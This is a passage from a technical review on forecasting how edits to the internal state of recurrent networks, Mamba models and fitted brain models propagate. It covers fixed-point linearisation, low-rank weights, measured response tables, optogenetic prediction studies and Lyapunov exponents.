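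Text moves the state more irregularly than a constant input does. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated type on three datasets. Their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, had about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve and negative words the other, so its position recorded the balance of positive and negative words so far. Such a curve is a line attractor, meaning that the state returns to it after a disturbance but barely moves along it without input.

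For a word x that appears k tokens before the end, their linear forecast of the final state's change is

```
J^k J_in x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (l_a · J_in x)
```

J_in is the Jacobian with respect to the input. Each term in the sum corresponds to one mode of the recurrent Jacobian J, with eigenvalue λ_a. The left eigenvector l_a determines how strongly the word drives that mode, and the right eigenvector r_a gives the direction in which the state moves. For the slowest mode, λ is almost 1, so the word's effect hardly depends on its position. Neutral words had almost no overlap with this mode's left eigenvector, while positive and negative words had overlaps of opposite sign.

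Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked how well this linear formula reproduced the LSTM. At every token, they gave the formula the true previous state and used the nearest fixed point. The predicted next state was off by about 10% of the true state's length. If a word moves the state by a tenth of its length, the error is as large as the movement. However, the 10% doesn't directly measure the error in an intervention forecast, because forecasting an edit's effect means subtracting two runs, which cancels any error common to both.

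When the linear formula ran on its own predictions, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the drop in accuracy seems to come from linearising this particular LSTM rather than from using a linear model.

### Words that change the next word's effect

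A single linearisation misses negation. If "good" counts +1 and "bad" counts −1, "not" has to add −2 before "good" and +2 before "bad", but in a linear network it adds the same amount to the score whatever follows it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) found how a GRU handles negation. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, and it takes about five to ten tokens to return. During that time the input Jacobian is different, so the next word has a different effect.

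They captured this with a correction to the input Jacobian:

```
J_in(h) ≈ J_in(h*) + Σ_p ((h − h*) · m_p) A_p
```

Here h* is a point on the line attractor, each m_p is a direction in state space, and A_p is the corresponding change in input sensitivity. The correction multiplies a displacement of the state by an input, so it is a second-order term, which linearisation drops. The nonlinearity that matters for this task is quite simple, since one such term accounted for 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifying words, two for 96% and three for 98%.

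Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested the mechanism by intervening on the GRU's state. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the displacements that modifying words cause. Removing the state's component in this plane at every token disrupted the effect of context but left the GRU able to add up positive and negative words. In a smaller test, they removed the component only from the learned starting state, which normally makes the first words of a review count for more. Test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Removing a random plane did not change it, so this small effect was specific to the plane identified from the Jacobians.

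For an edit in this plane, powers of the fixed-point Jacobian would predict a disturbance that fades in a few tokens and barely affects the score, even if the next word is "good" and the edit reverses that word's meaning. The product of Jacobians along the actual run gives a better forecast. It evaluates each Jacobian with the real word as input, so it includes the interaction between the edit and that word, although it still treats the edit as small.

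### Learning where to linearise

Using several fixed points raises the problem of choosing between them. The nearest one isn't necessarily the best guide, and errors build up as the forecast moves from one to the next. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train a second network to make the choice. At each step it takes the forecast's current state, a_{t-1}, and returns an expansion point e_t. The forecast then advances by the Jacobians at that point:

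```
a_t = e_t + J(e_t) (a_{t-1} − e_t) + J_in(e_t) (x_t − x*)
```

The reference input x* is usually zero. Training optimises the original recurrent network, the linear forecast and the choice of expansion points together. It rewards both systems for doing the task, penalises any gap between their states, and pushes each expansion point towards a true fixed point.

Smith and colleagues compared the switching forecast with ordinary fixed-point linearisation on two synthetic tasks, over ten random initialisations. They gave the ordinary method the true previous state at every step, because its errors would otherwise have made it diverge. The switching forecast used its own predictions for all 25 steps and still had a substantially smaller average error. This held for both a 100-unit GRU that stored three bits and a 128-unit plain network that summed one of two noisy signals and ignored the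 other.

The comparison is less favourable for studying an existing network, because joint training changes the network. In the three-bit task, a standard GRU had stable points for the memories and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU instead had eight points that only weakly attracted the state, even when training started from the standard GRU's weights. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from making the network easier to linearise. The reported errors are also for ordinary trials, and an edit could push the state into a region where the second network was not trained to choose an expansion point.

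Each step of the forecast is linear once the expansion point e_t is known, but e_t depends on the state. Two edits can lead to different expansion points, so their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. To forecast an edit's effect with this method, one has to run the switching system with and without the edit and subtract the results.

### Reading directions from low-rank weights

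A weight matrix for 1,000 units has a million entries, and no single entry says much about where a change goes. Some matrices have a simple structure that does. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied weights of the form

```
W = random part + m nᵀ / N
```

where N is the number of units and m and n are vectors with one entry per unit. The second part has rank one, because every column is a multiple of m. Its effect on an edit v is easy to read:

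```
(m nᵀ / N) v = m (n · v) / N
```

The vector n determines which changes the structured part transmits, and m is the direction in which it sends them. An edit of any size at right angles to n has no effect through this part. For example, in a four-unit network with m = (1, 1, 0, 0) and n = (0, 0, 4, 0), raising the third unit by 1 raises the first two by 1 at the next step, while raising the fourth has no effect through this part.

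Each further pass through the structured part multiplies the change by the overlap between the two vectors, m · n / N. In the four-unit example the overlap is zero, so the change stops after one step. A factor above 1 makes a small change grow, but in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's network the tanh units eventually saturate, which stops the growth. A large enough overlap gives the network two stable states, and a strong input along n can eliminate one of them. The random weights add activity in other directions and reduce the average slope of the units, which weakens the structured response. Their theory accounts for these effects on average in large networks with weak structured weights that are unrelated to the random ones.

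Trained networks don't usually have such clean weights, but one can split any weight matrix into rank-one pieces and keep the strongest. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested how much this leaves out. Their simulated agents moved along a track and had to stop in a reward zone. On half the trials nothing marked the zone, so the network had to compute the agent's position from its speed inputs. The two strongest pieces of the network's recurrent weights were on average about five times as strong as the mean of the rest, and the activity they drove closely followed the agent's position.

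With only the five strongest pieces, the network earned more than 75% of the rewards, but it needed at least 224 pieces to exceed 99%. The weaker pieces mattered more at unfamiliar speeds. When the agent moved at half its usual speed, a network with 128 pieces earned no rewards on the unmarked trials.

Hawes and Nolan changed the speed signal for one step, which made the network's position estimate overshoot or undershoot. The full network corrected most of this error at the next step, but the error remained when they cut the weights down to the two strongest components just before that step. A forecast based on only those two components would therefore have wrongly predicted that the error would last.

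Many weak connections together produce the correction. Removing the connections from the weaker pieces to either of the two strongest pieces reduced reward on unmarked trials to zero, while removing the inputs to the weaker pieces had almost no effect. A forecast that drops small weights because each looks negligible on its own would miss their combined effect.

### A linear network with the same statistics

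Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic treat the random part of the weights as a disturbance with known average properties. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, considers networks whose weights are entirely random and asks how the activities of different units vary together. At each frequency, their covariance matrix approaches

```
c M M†      with M = (I − S W)^{-1}
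```

S is the average response of one unit to its own input, c is the strength of a noise source, and † is the conjugate transpose. The matrix M is the total-response formula for a linear network, with S W in place of A. A strongly nonlinear network, even a chaotic one, therefore has nearly the same covariances as a linear network that has the same weights and receives independent noise at each unit. Shen and Hu proposed the covariance formula earlier. Clark derives it for large networks with independent random weights and steady activity statistics, and confirms it in simulations with up to 10,000 units. The typical relative error in the covariance of two different units falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of units.

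This linear network can forecast what small pushes do on average, but not what one push will do in one run. Suppose a small push to unit A raises unit B by 1 at half of all moments and lowers it by 1 at the other half. The average response is zero, even though every push has an effect of size 1. Something similar happens in a chaotic network. The response to a push at a particular moment grows exponentially, at a rate that Lyapunov exponents measure, while Clark assumes that the average over many moments fades. A related formula in the paper gives this average response, which is why the equivalence can forecast it.

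Treating part of each unit's activity as noise is another obstacle to predicting the effects of an edit. Clark splits the activity into a linear response to the unit's input and a remainder. The remainders are so weakly correlated that independent noise can replace them in covariance calculations. But in the real network the remainder depends on the unit's input, so an edit changes it, while the linear network's noise stays the same. Training also makes the weights depend on one another, whereas the derivation assumes they are independent.

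### Deletion tests in trained networks

Activity statistics can also fail to predict the effect of silencing a single neuron. Hawes and Nolan silenced neurons in their track-running network and measured how far each silencing moved the place where the agent was most likely to stop. They compared this shift with the neuron's loading on the main patterns of activity, which measures how closely the neuron follows them. Neurons with similar loadings often had very different effects when silenced. A loading describes a neuron's activity during the task, but the effect of silencing the neuron depends on its outgoing weights and on the slopes of the units that receive its output.

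Perturbing fewer than 2% of the neurons shifted the stopping place in a predictable direction when those neurons were chosen by their measured effects. Choosing neurons by loadings alone required larger groups. Scaling the chosen neurons' output to 0.3 or 2.25 times its normal value, instead of deleting them, also moved the stopping place. Choosing neurons by measured effect required running the deletions first, so these results show that influence is concentrated in a few neurons, but not that the weights would have identified them.

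Patterns that account for little of the activity can also strongly affect performance. The sixth-largest pattern accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%.

In at least one trained network, researchers could read much of the spread directly from the raw weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value per square of the board. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the player will move in a particular direction from there. Together, these path channels hold the network's plan.

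A convolution kernel is a small block of weights that the network applies at every square of the board, so it describes how a value at any square affects the neighbouring squares at the next update. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a planned move to the right by adding another on the next square to the right. Others extend the path backwards from the targets, and a weaker set lets the path turn. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which the same kernels spread back along the path until that part of the plan disappears and an alternative can replace it.

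They tested the role of the path channels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current input and the other channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 points.

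Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels more directly by changing their values to make the network choose a different move, using 10,000 recorded steps. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and edits to the channels that encode the immediate next action succeeded about 99% of the time. Edits to the player-movement channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time. They attribute this lower rate to steps on which the player was pushing a box, when those channels have no influence on the move. The same edit can therefore work or fail depending on the situation, even when the channel's meaning is clear.

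The kernels also showed which weights to edit. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and longer paths tended to be unstable. Multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 stabilized longer paths enough for the network to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. In the track-running network, however, multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 cut reward to 12.8%. The two networks have different tasks and architectures, but scaling selected kernels is also a different intervention from scaling every recurrent weight.

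In the Sokoban network, the raw weights predict which squares a change will reach and whether it will extend or erase the plan. They predict its size less reliably, because each kernel feeds a gate or a tanh unit whose slope depends on the current board. Prediction is easier here than in most networks because the same small kernel applies at every square and a person can check the channels' meanings against the next move.

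## Can measured responses predict interventions not yet tried?

Few networks have weights as readable as the Sokoban network's, but researchers can also forecast the effects of interventions without reading weights. They briefly change each unit of a trained model, record how the model responds, and use these responses to predict the effects of other interventions.

This takes one unchanged run and one further run per unit. In the run for unit j, the experimenter adds a pulse of size δ to that unit at one token, keeps the text fixed, and records how far every unit differs from the unchanged run at each later token. Dividing by δ gives the response per unit of change. The responses after k tokens form a table R_k, with one column for each pulsed unit. The forecast for edits v_1, v_2, … at tokens s_1, s_2, … is then

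```
d_t ≈ R_{t−s_1} v_1 + R_{t−s_2} v_2 + …
```

In a fixed linear network, R_k equals A^k and the forecast is exact. In a nonlinear network, one advantage of a measured table over a Jacobian is that the pulse can be as large as the intended edit. For the saturated tanh unit described earlier, a table measured with a large downward pulse would include the drop that the Jacobian misses.

The table also reduces the number of runs needed. For a network of 1,000 units, 1,001 runs are enough to forecast the effects of editing any of the 499,500 pairs of units.

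### Testing the assumptions

The forecast assumes that responses scale with the size of the edit, that the responses to different edits add, and that responses are the same in other contexts. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Suppose a gate g multiplies a signal s, both equal 1, and we measure the product.

| Assumption | Test | Result for the product g × s |
|---|---|---|
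| Responses scale with size | Pulse one unit by δ, 2δ and −δ, and check that the responses are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −1 | Passes: raising s by 1 or 2 raises the product by 1 or 2 |
| Responses add | Pulse two units separately and then together, and compare the joint response with the sum | Fails: raising s or g by 1 adds 1, but raising both adds 3 |
| Responses do not depend on context | Repeat the same pulse at another token or in another text | Fails: where g is 0, raising s has no effect |

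Vectors added to a Mamba state give a different pattern: their effects on the edited layer's state-space output fail only the context test.

Testing every pair of units would require the measurements that prediction is meant to avoid, so in practice one tests a random sample of pairs, along with the combinations one plans to use. The comparison of predicted and measured responses should include their size, because the correlation would still be perfect if every prediction were double the measured response.

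### Pulsing a model of a brain

Neuroscientists can't rerun a brain with one value changed, so some fit a network to recordings and intervene on the network instead. Comparing the resulting forecast with real stimulation mixes two errors:

```
brain − forecast = (brain − rerun of fitted model) + (rerun of fitted model − forecast)
```

The first bracket is the error of the fit, and the second is the error of the forecasting method. These errors can partly cancel, so a good match doesn't prove that both are small. When someone edits a language model, the first bracket is zero because the forecast is about the model itself.

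Luo, Peng and colleagues measured a response table in this way in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, and called the method neural perturbational inference. For each of 800 people, they trained a network to predict the next time point of a functional MRI scan from the previous three. The network is feedforward, but it can be run like a recurrent one by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. They raised the activity of each of 360 cortical regions in turn by half a standard deviation and recorded how the next prediction changed. Because the response depends on the state of the brain, they repeated this at every time point and averaged the results.

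They first checked the method on an artificial recurrent network, which they could also pulse directly. The table from the fitted network had a correlation of 0.95 with the table from the original, and the agreement was stable across pulse sizes. Both tables contain responses to single pulses, so this is good evidence about the fit, but it doesn't show whether the response to several pulses is the sum of the responses to each one.

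Luo and colleagues compared their table with the brain's responses to electrical stimulation in 613 epilepsy patients. The correlation was 0.33, against 0.20 for a table of ordinary correlations between the regions' activity. The pulsed model therefore predicted the responses better, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The source of the remaining variation is unclear. The networks may fit the brain poorly, and averaging over states may hide real differences between those states. The scans and the stimulation data also came from different people, and MRI measures slow changes in blood oxygen while the electrodes record electrical activity.

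### A circuit with known responses

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) removed some of this uncertainty by using a simulated zebrafish. They modelled 36 units of the circuit that turns visual motion into swimming commands, and they knew every connection.

Context can greatly change how long a pulse lasts in the circuit. The first eight units keep 99% of their value at each step while the fish rests and 99.8% while it swims. After 256 steps, about 8% of a pulse is left if the fish is resting and 60% if it is swimming. A table that averaged the two contexts equally would predict 34%, which is too high for rest and too low for swimming.

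Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and revise code for models of the circuit, and kept the versions that best predicted the activity under three patterns of visual motion. A second search also received the circuit's layout, including which connections exist but not their strengths. They then compared the best model from each search with the true circuit, using the Jacobian and the response over 256 steps after starting with either one unit or all units active. They averaged the Jacobian over 11 states, from all units at 0 to all units at 1, because many units could have slopes close to zero at any single state.

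| Error of the best model | Search without the layout | Search with the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar visual motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, a fourth pattern withheld from training | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Averaged Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Response to initial activity, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Response to initial activity, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so both models were almost perfect on familiar motion. But the model without the layout had learned the wrong mechanism. It relied on connections between units within a middle layer, although the real circuit has no such connections, and it largely missed that layer's dependence on the units before it. Its error on the withheld pattern was unusually large, since the median for the 50 best models from the same search was 0.008. But those models had a median Jacobian error of 7.58, so the wrong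 connections were typical.

These comparisons test how well a model's Jacobian and responses match the circuit's. Even an accurate averaged Jacobian would poorly predict responses in a swimming fish if it came from a resting one.

### Optogenetic perturbations withheld from training

Optogenetics uses light to control neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to undisturbed activity, then predicted the effect of each light perturbation by rerunning the fitted network, without a response table. Prediction errors therefore come from the fit, which includes how the network represents the light, and are not evidence about whether responses add or scale.

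The first test used two artificial circuits, each with two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. Only one circuit has connections from B back to A. Without perturbation, the circuits behave almost identically, and in both, about half the trials are "hits", in which the two areas become active together.

One fitted network was generic, with smooth units and unrestricted connections. The other had four biological constraints: its neurons spiked, each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets (Dale's law), inhibitory connections stayed within an area, and a penalty kept connections between areas sparse.

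The generic network fitted undisturbed test trials slightly better than the constrained network. Its distances from the two circuits' activity were 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the constrained network. When Sourmpis and colleagues perturbed area B, the average distance rose to 1.19 for the generic network and 0.26 for the constrained one. The generic network's prediction of the change in hit rate was off by 48.5 percentage points, and the constrained network's by 7. Silencing B made every trial a hit in the generic network, although the true hit rate changed by at most about 3 points.

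Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement, while spiking made no significant difference. Sourmpis and colleagues attribute this to the way light silences an area, which is by exciting the inhibitory neurons there. If a fitted network has inhibitory connections from area B to area A that the real circuit lacks, exciting B's inhibitory neurons also suppresses A directly. Undisturbed activity contains little evidence against such connections, so the local inhibition constraint has to rule them out.

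The constrained network's advantage was smaller in mice. The animals had learned to lick for water after feeling a touch on a whisker, and the networks modelled 1,500 neurons from six brain areas. The generic network again fitted undisturbed trials better, with a distance of 0.62 against the constrained network's 0.76. But when the experimenters silenced one area at a time, the generic network's predictions of the change in licking were off by 21 percentage points on average, against 16 for the constrained network. The constrained network underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. The comparison covers only behaviour, because nobody recorded neural activity while the areas were silenced.

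In their reply to reviewers, Sourmpis and colleagues agree that training on perturbed trials would probably improve the predictions. They did not do this because they had too few such trials and wanted to test generalisation.

They also tested a first-order forecast in simulation, with a fitted network standing in for the mouse. The gradient of the jaw movement with respect to each neuron's input predicts the effect of a small stimulation:

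```
change in movement ≈ sum over stimulated neurons and times of (gradient × added input)
```

For each 100-millisecond window, the researchers chose the 20 neurons with the highest or lowest gradients and repeated the trial with the same random numbers. Stimulating the high-gradient neurons increased the movement, and stimulating the low-gradient neurons reduced it. The gradients came from the simulated circuit itself, so this tests the forecasting method without any error from fitting a model. The result mainly confirms the direction of the effects, which is easier to predict than their size.

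A further simulation used gradients from the most similar stored trial, because a real experiment would leave no time to compute new ones. The jaw still moved in the intended direction, which suggests that gradients computed in one context can be used in another that is sufficiently similar.

### Linear and nonlinear fits under stimulation

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, compared a linear and a nonlinear model of the same recordings. Both have a small hidden state x, from which a learned function predicts the recorded activity. The state follows

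```
x_{t+1} = m_t ⊙ g(x_t) + B u_t + noise
```

Here u_t is the stimulation, and B determines which coordinates of the state it reaches. The mask m_t is 0 for those coordinates and 1 for the rest, so stimulation replaces their values, as activation patching does, instead of adding to them, as steering does. The function g is a matrix in the linear model and a small neural network in the nonlinear model. The training data included stimulation trials, unlike the data Sourmpis and colleagues used for training.

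They measured accuracy in two ways. In reconstruction, the model receives the whole recording and reproduces it. In a rollout, the model estimates the starting state from activity before the stimulation, then forecasts the activity that follows using only that state and which stimulation will be applied.

The first recordings came from 96 electrodes in one macaque's prefrontal cortex, over 14 sessions with 686 control trials and 685 stimulation trials at 12 sites. The nonlinear model reconstructed held-out trials of both kinds better than the linear model did. The gap in rollout accuracy was largest on stimulation trials, with no comparable gap on control trials, so the linear model could forecast undisturbed activity about as well as the nonlinear one and still do worse on an intervention.

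This can happen in a single unit. If its next value is tanh(x) and x normally stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the linear rule "next value = x" is never off by more than about 1.3%. If stimulation pushes x to 2, the next value is 0.96, but the linear rule predicts 2. The undisturbed data contain almost no sign of this error, because x stays where the curve is nearly straight.

The second dataset came from one epilepsy patient, with 99 recording channels and 423 single-pulse trials at 50 sites. At sites used in training, the linear and nonlinear models reconstructed held-out trials equally well, but the nonlinear model's rollouts were significantly better. Tolle and colleagues also withheld one site from training entirely and predicted its column of B from the electrode's position. The rollout correlation at that site was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The site had only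 ten test trials and was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest training site, so the result doesn't extend to distant parts of the brain.

Tolle and colleagues then simulated pulses at 77 sites in the fitted models, 33 of which had never received real stimulation, and isolated each response by subtracting a run without the pulse. In the nonlinear model, sites in tissue that doctors had linked to the patient's seizures produced larger and longer responses than healthy sites. The linear model showed no such difference in size or duration. They call this a pilot because many of the sites were far from any real stimulation that could confirm the responses.

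The generic network in the mouse study and the zebrafish models without the layout were also nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone isn't enough. The training data also have to show how the system responds when perturbed. In simulations of a system with two stable states, Tolle and colleagues increased the number of stimulation pulses in the training data from none to about 600, and the accuracy of the recovered hidden state rose from near chance to almost perfect. With the number of pulses fixed, varying their strength helped more than varying their timing. When the model recovered the wrong hidden state, rollout accuracy fell but reconstruction accuracy stayed high.

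## How long does an effect last, and when does it grow?

In the simulated zebrafish circuit, a pulse lasted much longer during swimming because the units kept 99.8% of their value at each step instead of 99%. When a keep factor is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change how long an effect lasts. If a mode keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, half of a change is left after

```
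ln 2 / (−ln a)
```

steps.

| Keep factor | Steps until half is left | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.998 | 346 | 2,300 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,600 |

When a state's coordinates mix, the eigenvalues of A replace the keep factors. If an eigenvalue is negative or complex, the formula uses its absolute value, and the change flips sign or rotates as it fades.

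For a selective layer, a^k is replaced by the product of the keep factors for each token. Using the average factor instead gives a forecast that is too high. Suppose nine tokens each keep 99% of a mode and one token keeps 5%. The average factor is 0.896, which predicts that 33% of the mode remains after all ten tokens, but the product is only 4.6%.

The half-life of a change in a Mamba mode, measured in tokens, depends on the step sizes. For a mode with entry −1, half of the change is gone once the step sizes since the edit add up to 0.69. That takes 69 tokens if each step size is 0.01, 7 tokens if each is 0.1, and a single token if its step size is 0.69.

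### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues give the eventual rate of decay, but a change can grow a great deal first. Take two units with

```
A = | 0.9   5   |
    | 0     0.9 |
```

At each step, each unit keeps 90% of its value, and five times unit 2's value is added to unit 1. If we raise unit 2 by 1, unit 1 changes by 5k × 0.9^(k−1) after k steps, because the change can pass from unit 2 to unit 1 at any of the k steps and is multiplied by 0.9 at each of the others. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but the half-life of about 7 steps that they suggest doesn't describe this response.

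| Steps since the change | Unit 2 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.015 |

The effect on unit 1 does not fall below the size of the original change until step 55. A forecast based on the eigenvalues alone would have put the effect at 0.35 by step 10.

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most that the matrix can multiply the size of any change, and for this A it is about 5.2. The largest singular value of A^k gives the same limit for k steps, so computing it for several values of k shows how far a change could grow before it fades. If the eigenvectors of A are at right angles, the largest singular value equals the size of the largest eigenvalue, so a fixed network with all eigenvalues below 1 in size can't produce this growth.

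A change to the state of a single Mamba layer can't grow either, whatever the text, because the layer's diagonal matrices never mix the modes and the change in each mode shrinks at every token.

A stack of Mamba layers is different, because each layer writes what it receives from the layer below into its own state. Suppose one mode in each layer keeps 90% of its value at each token, and each layer passes its change to the next with a weight of 1. If the gates are held fixed, a change of 1 in the lowest state adds k × 0.9^k to the second layer's state after k tokens. This peaks at 3.5, at tokens 9 and 10. The peak is 25.7 in a third layer, at tokens 18 and 19, and about 212 in a fourth, at tokens 27 and 28. The peak is later and higher in each successive layer because each one accumulates a signal that is already spread over many tokens.

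Real stacks are rarely this simple. Each layer combines many modes with positive and negative weights, so their contributions partly cancel, and normalisation limits the size of each layer's input. The upper layers' gates also respond to the change. Still, the example shows that an effect may not decay across the whole stack, at least for the first few dozen tokens, even if each layer on its own would make it decay.

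### Average growth rates

A real run has a different Jacobian at every token, so it has no single set of eigenvalues. Lyapunov exponents describe it instead. They are the average rates at which small changes grow or shrink over a long run, and the largest is

```
λ_max = limit of (1/T) ln ‖J_T … J_2 J_1‖   as T grows
```

where the double bars stand for the largest singular value. With an exponent of −0.01, a small change halves in about 69 steps. A positive exponent means that small changes grow exponentially until the nonlinearity limits them, which is the usual sign of chaos. A state with N coordinates has N exponents, one for each independent direction of change, as *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) explains.

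Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians together gives poor estimates of all but the largest exponent, because every column of the product turns towards the fastest-growing direction. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a standard method. It starts with a set of perpendicular vectors, multiplies them by the Jacobian at each step, records how much each one stretches, and makes them perpendicular again. Each exponent is the average logarithm of one vector's stretch. The paper averages over ten input sequences of 100 steps, by which point the estimates had almost stopped changing.

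The theory they use guarantees the same exponents for all sequences from one source with steady statistics. The exponents may differ for another source, so values measured on novels might not hold for computer code.

### The sign of the exponent in Mamba

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer's state is never positive. The Jacobian of each step is exp(Δ_t A), so the product over a text is the exponential of a sum, and the exponent comes out as

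```
λ_max = (entry of A) × (average step size)
```

for the slowest mode. The entries of A are never positive and the step sizes are never negative, so this is zero or below. The proof uses no other property of the weights and therefore covers trained and untrained models alike. The formula also gives a half-life: with an entry of −1 and an average step size of 0.1, the exponent is −0.1, and a change halves in about 7 tokens.

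The proof covers one layer, but the argument extends to a stack if the text is fixed. A layer's state never affects the layers below it, and its gates don't depend on that state, so the Jacobian of the whole stack is triangular, with only keep factors on its diagonal. If the text has steady statistics and the links between layers are bounded, the keep factors alone determine the exponents. The links, which include the response of the upper layers' gates, can cause temporary growth but can't make an exponent positive.

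An exponent of exactly zero still allows slow, unlimited growth. If two modes in successive layers both kept their full state from one token to the next, a change in the lower one would add the same amount to the upper one at every token. The argument also fails once the model's generated text is fed back as input, because a change can then re-enter through the first layer.

Halloran and colleagues wanted to know whether computing with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would destabilise Mamba. The exponent describes how a single error grows or shrinks, but the lower precision adds a new error at every token. In a mode that keeps 99.9% of its value at each token, equal errors can accumulate to 1,000 times the size of one error without exponential growth.

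In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, two 16-bit formats changed Mamba's accuracy by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41 points. Accuracy is a coarse measure of stability, though, because a model can change many of its answers and still get the same number right.

### Gates as makers of slow modes

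No such theorem fixes the sign for networks whose gates read the state. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what gates do in large networks with random weights, in continuous time. Leaving out the equations for the gates, their model is

```
dh/dt = σ_z ⊙ ( −h + J (tanh(g h) ⊙ σ_r) ) + input
```

J holds the random weights, and g is a gain that sets how steeply the units respond. The update gate σ_z sets how fast each unit changes, and the output gate σ_r scales what each unit sends to the others. Both gates depend on the activity of the whole network.

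When a unit's update gate is near zero, the unit hardly moves, so a change to it lasts. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues made the update gates more switch-like, the Lyapunov exponents moved towards zero and more of the Jacobian's eigenvalues gathered near zero, which in continuous time means neither growth nor decay. Without an output gate that responds to activity, a network at rest becomes unstable when the gain passes 2. Perfectly switch-like update gates turn the resulting chaos into a state where changes neither grow nor fade, for gains up to about 6.2. In a simulation with steep but not perfectly switch-like gates, the effect of a push along a slow direction lasted long after the push ended, while the effect of a push in an unrelated direction soon faded.

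The output gate has the opposite tendency, and making it more sensitive raised all the exponents. At gains between about 1.6 and 2, a sensitive enough output gate creates chaotic activity alongside a resting state that is still stable. A small push to the resting network fades, but a constant input can set off chaos. In a finite network the chaos eventually dies out, though it lasts longer in larger networks. The Jacobian at rest would predict that every edit fades, even one large enough to start this temporary chaos.

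Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, found that the gates in standard GRUs and LSTMs have similarly separate roles, again with random weights. The GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate can produce many slow modes. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates control the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue.

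Mamba's step size acts like an update gate. Mamba's output gate can't destabilise its own layer the way σ_r can, because the gate's output doesn't feed back into that layer's state while the text is fixed.

For trained GRUs and LSTMs, the sign has to be computed separately for each network. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) predicts that a network that has learned long-range dependencies should have some exponents close to zero. The LSTM that classified reviews fits this prediction, since its slowest eigenvalue was almost 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. However, that eigenvalue was measured near fixed points, not averaged over whole texts. Vogt and colleagues followed LSTMs as they learned to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. The exponents changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then settled near their final values, so exponents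 computed for the random starting weights would have been poor estimates of the trained network's exponents.

When the exponent is negative, sufficiently small changes fade, but larger ones may not. The tanh unit with a weight of 1.5 and no input has two stable points, 0.86 and −0.86, and the exponent is negative at both. An edit of −1 at the upper point still moves the unit permanently to the lower one.

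### How much early tokens still matter

An exponent describes the state, and a long-lasting change in the state may have little effect on the model's predictions. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, introduced a measure of the effect on predictions, called Effective Remembrance. They give a model a text up to position T and record its probabilities for the next token. Then they remove all tokens before position t and record the probabilities again:

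```
EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ | q(token | full text) − q(token | text from t onwards) |
```

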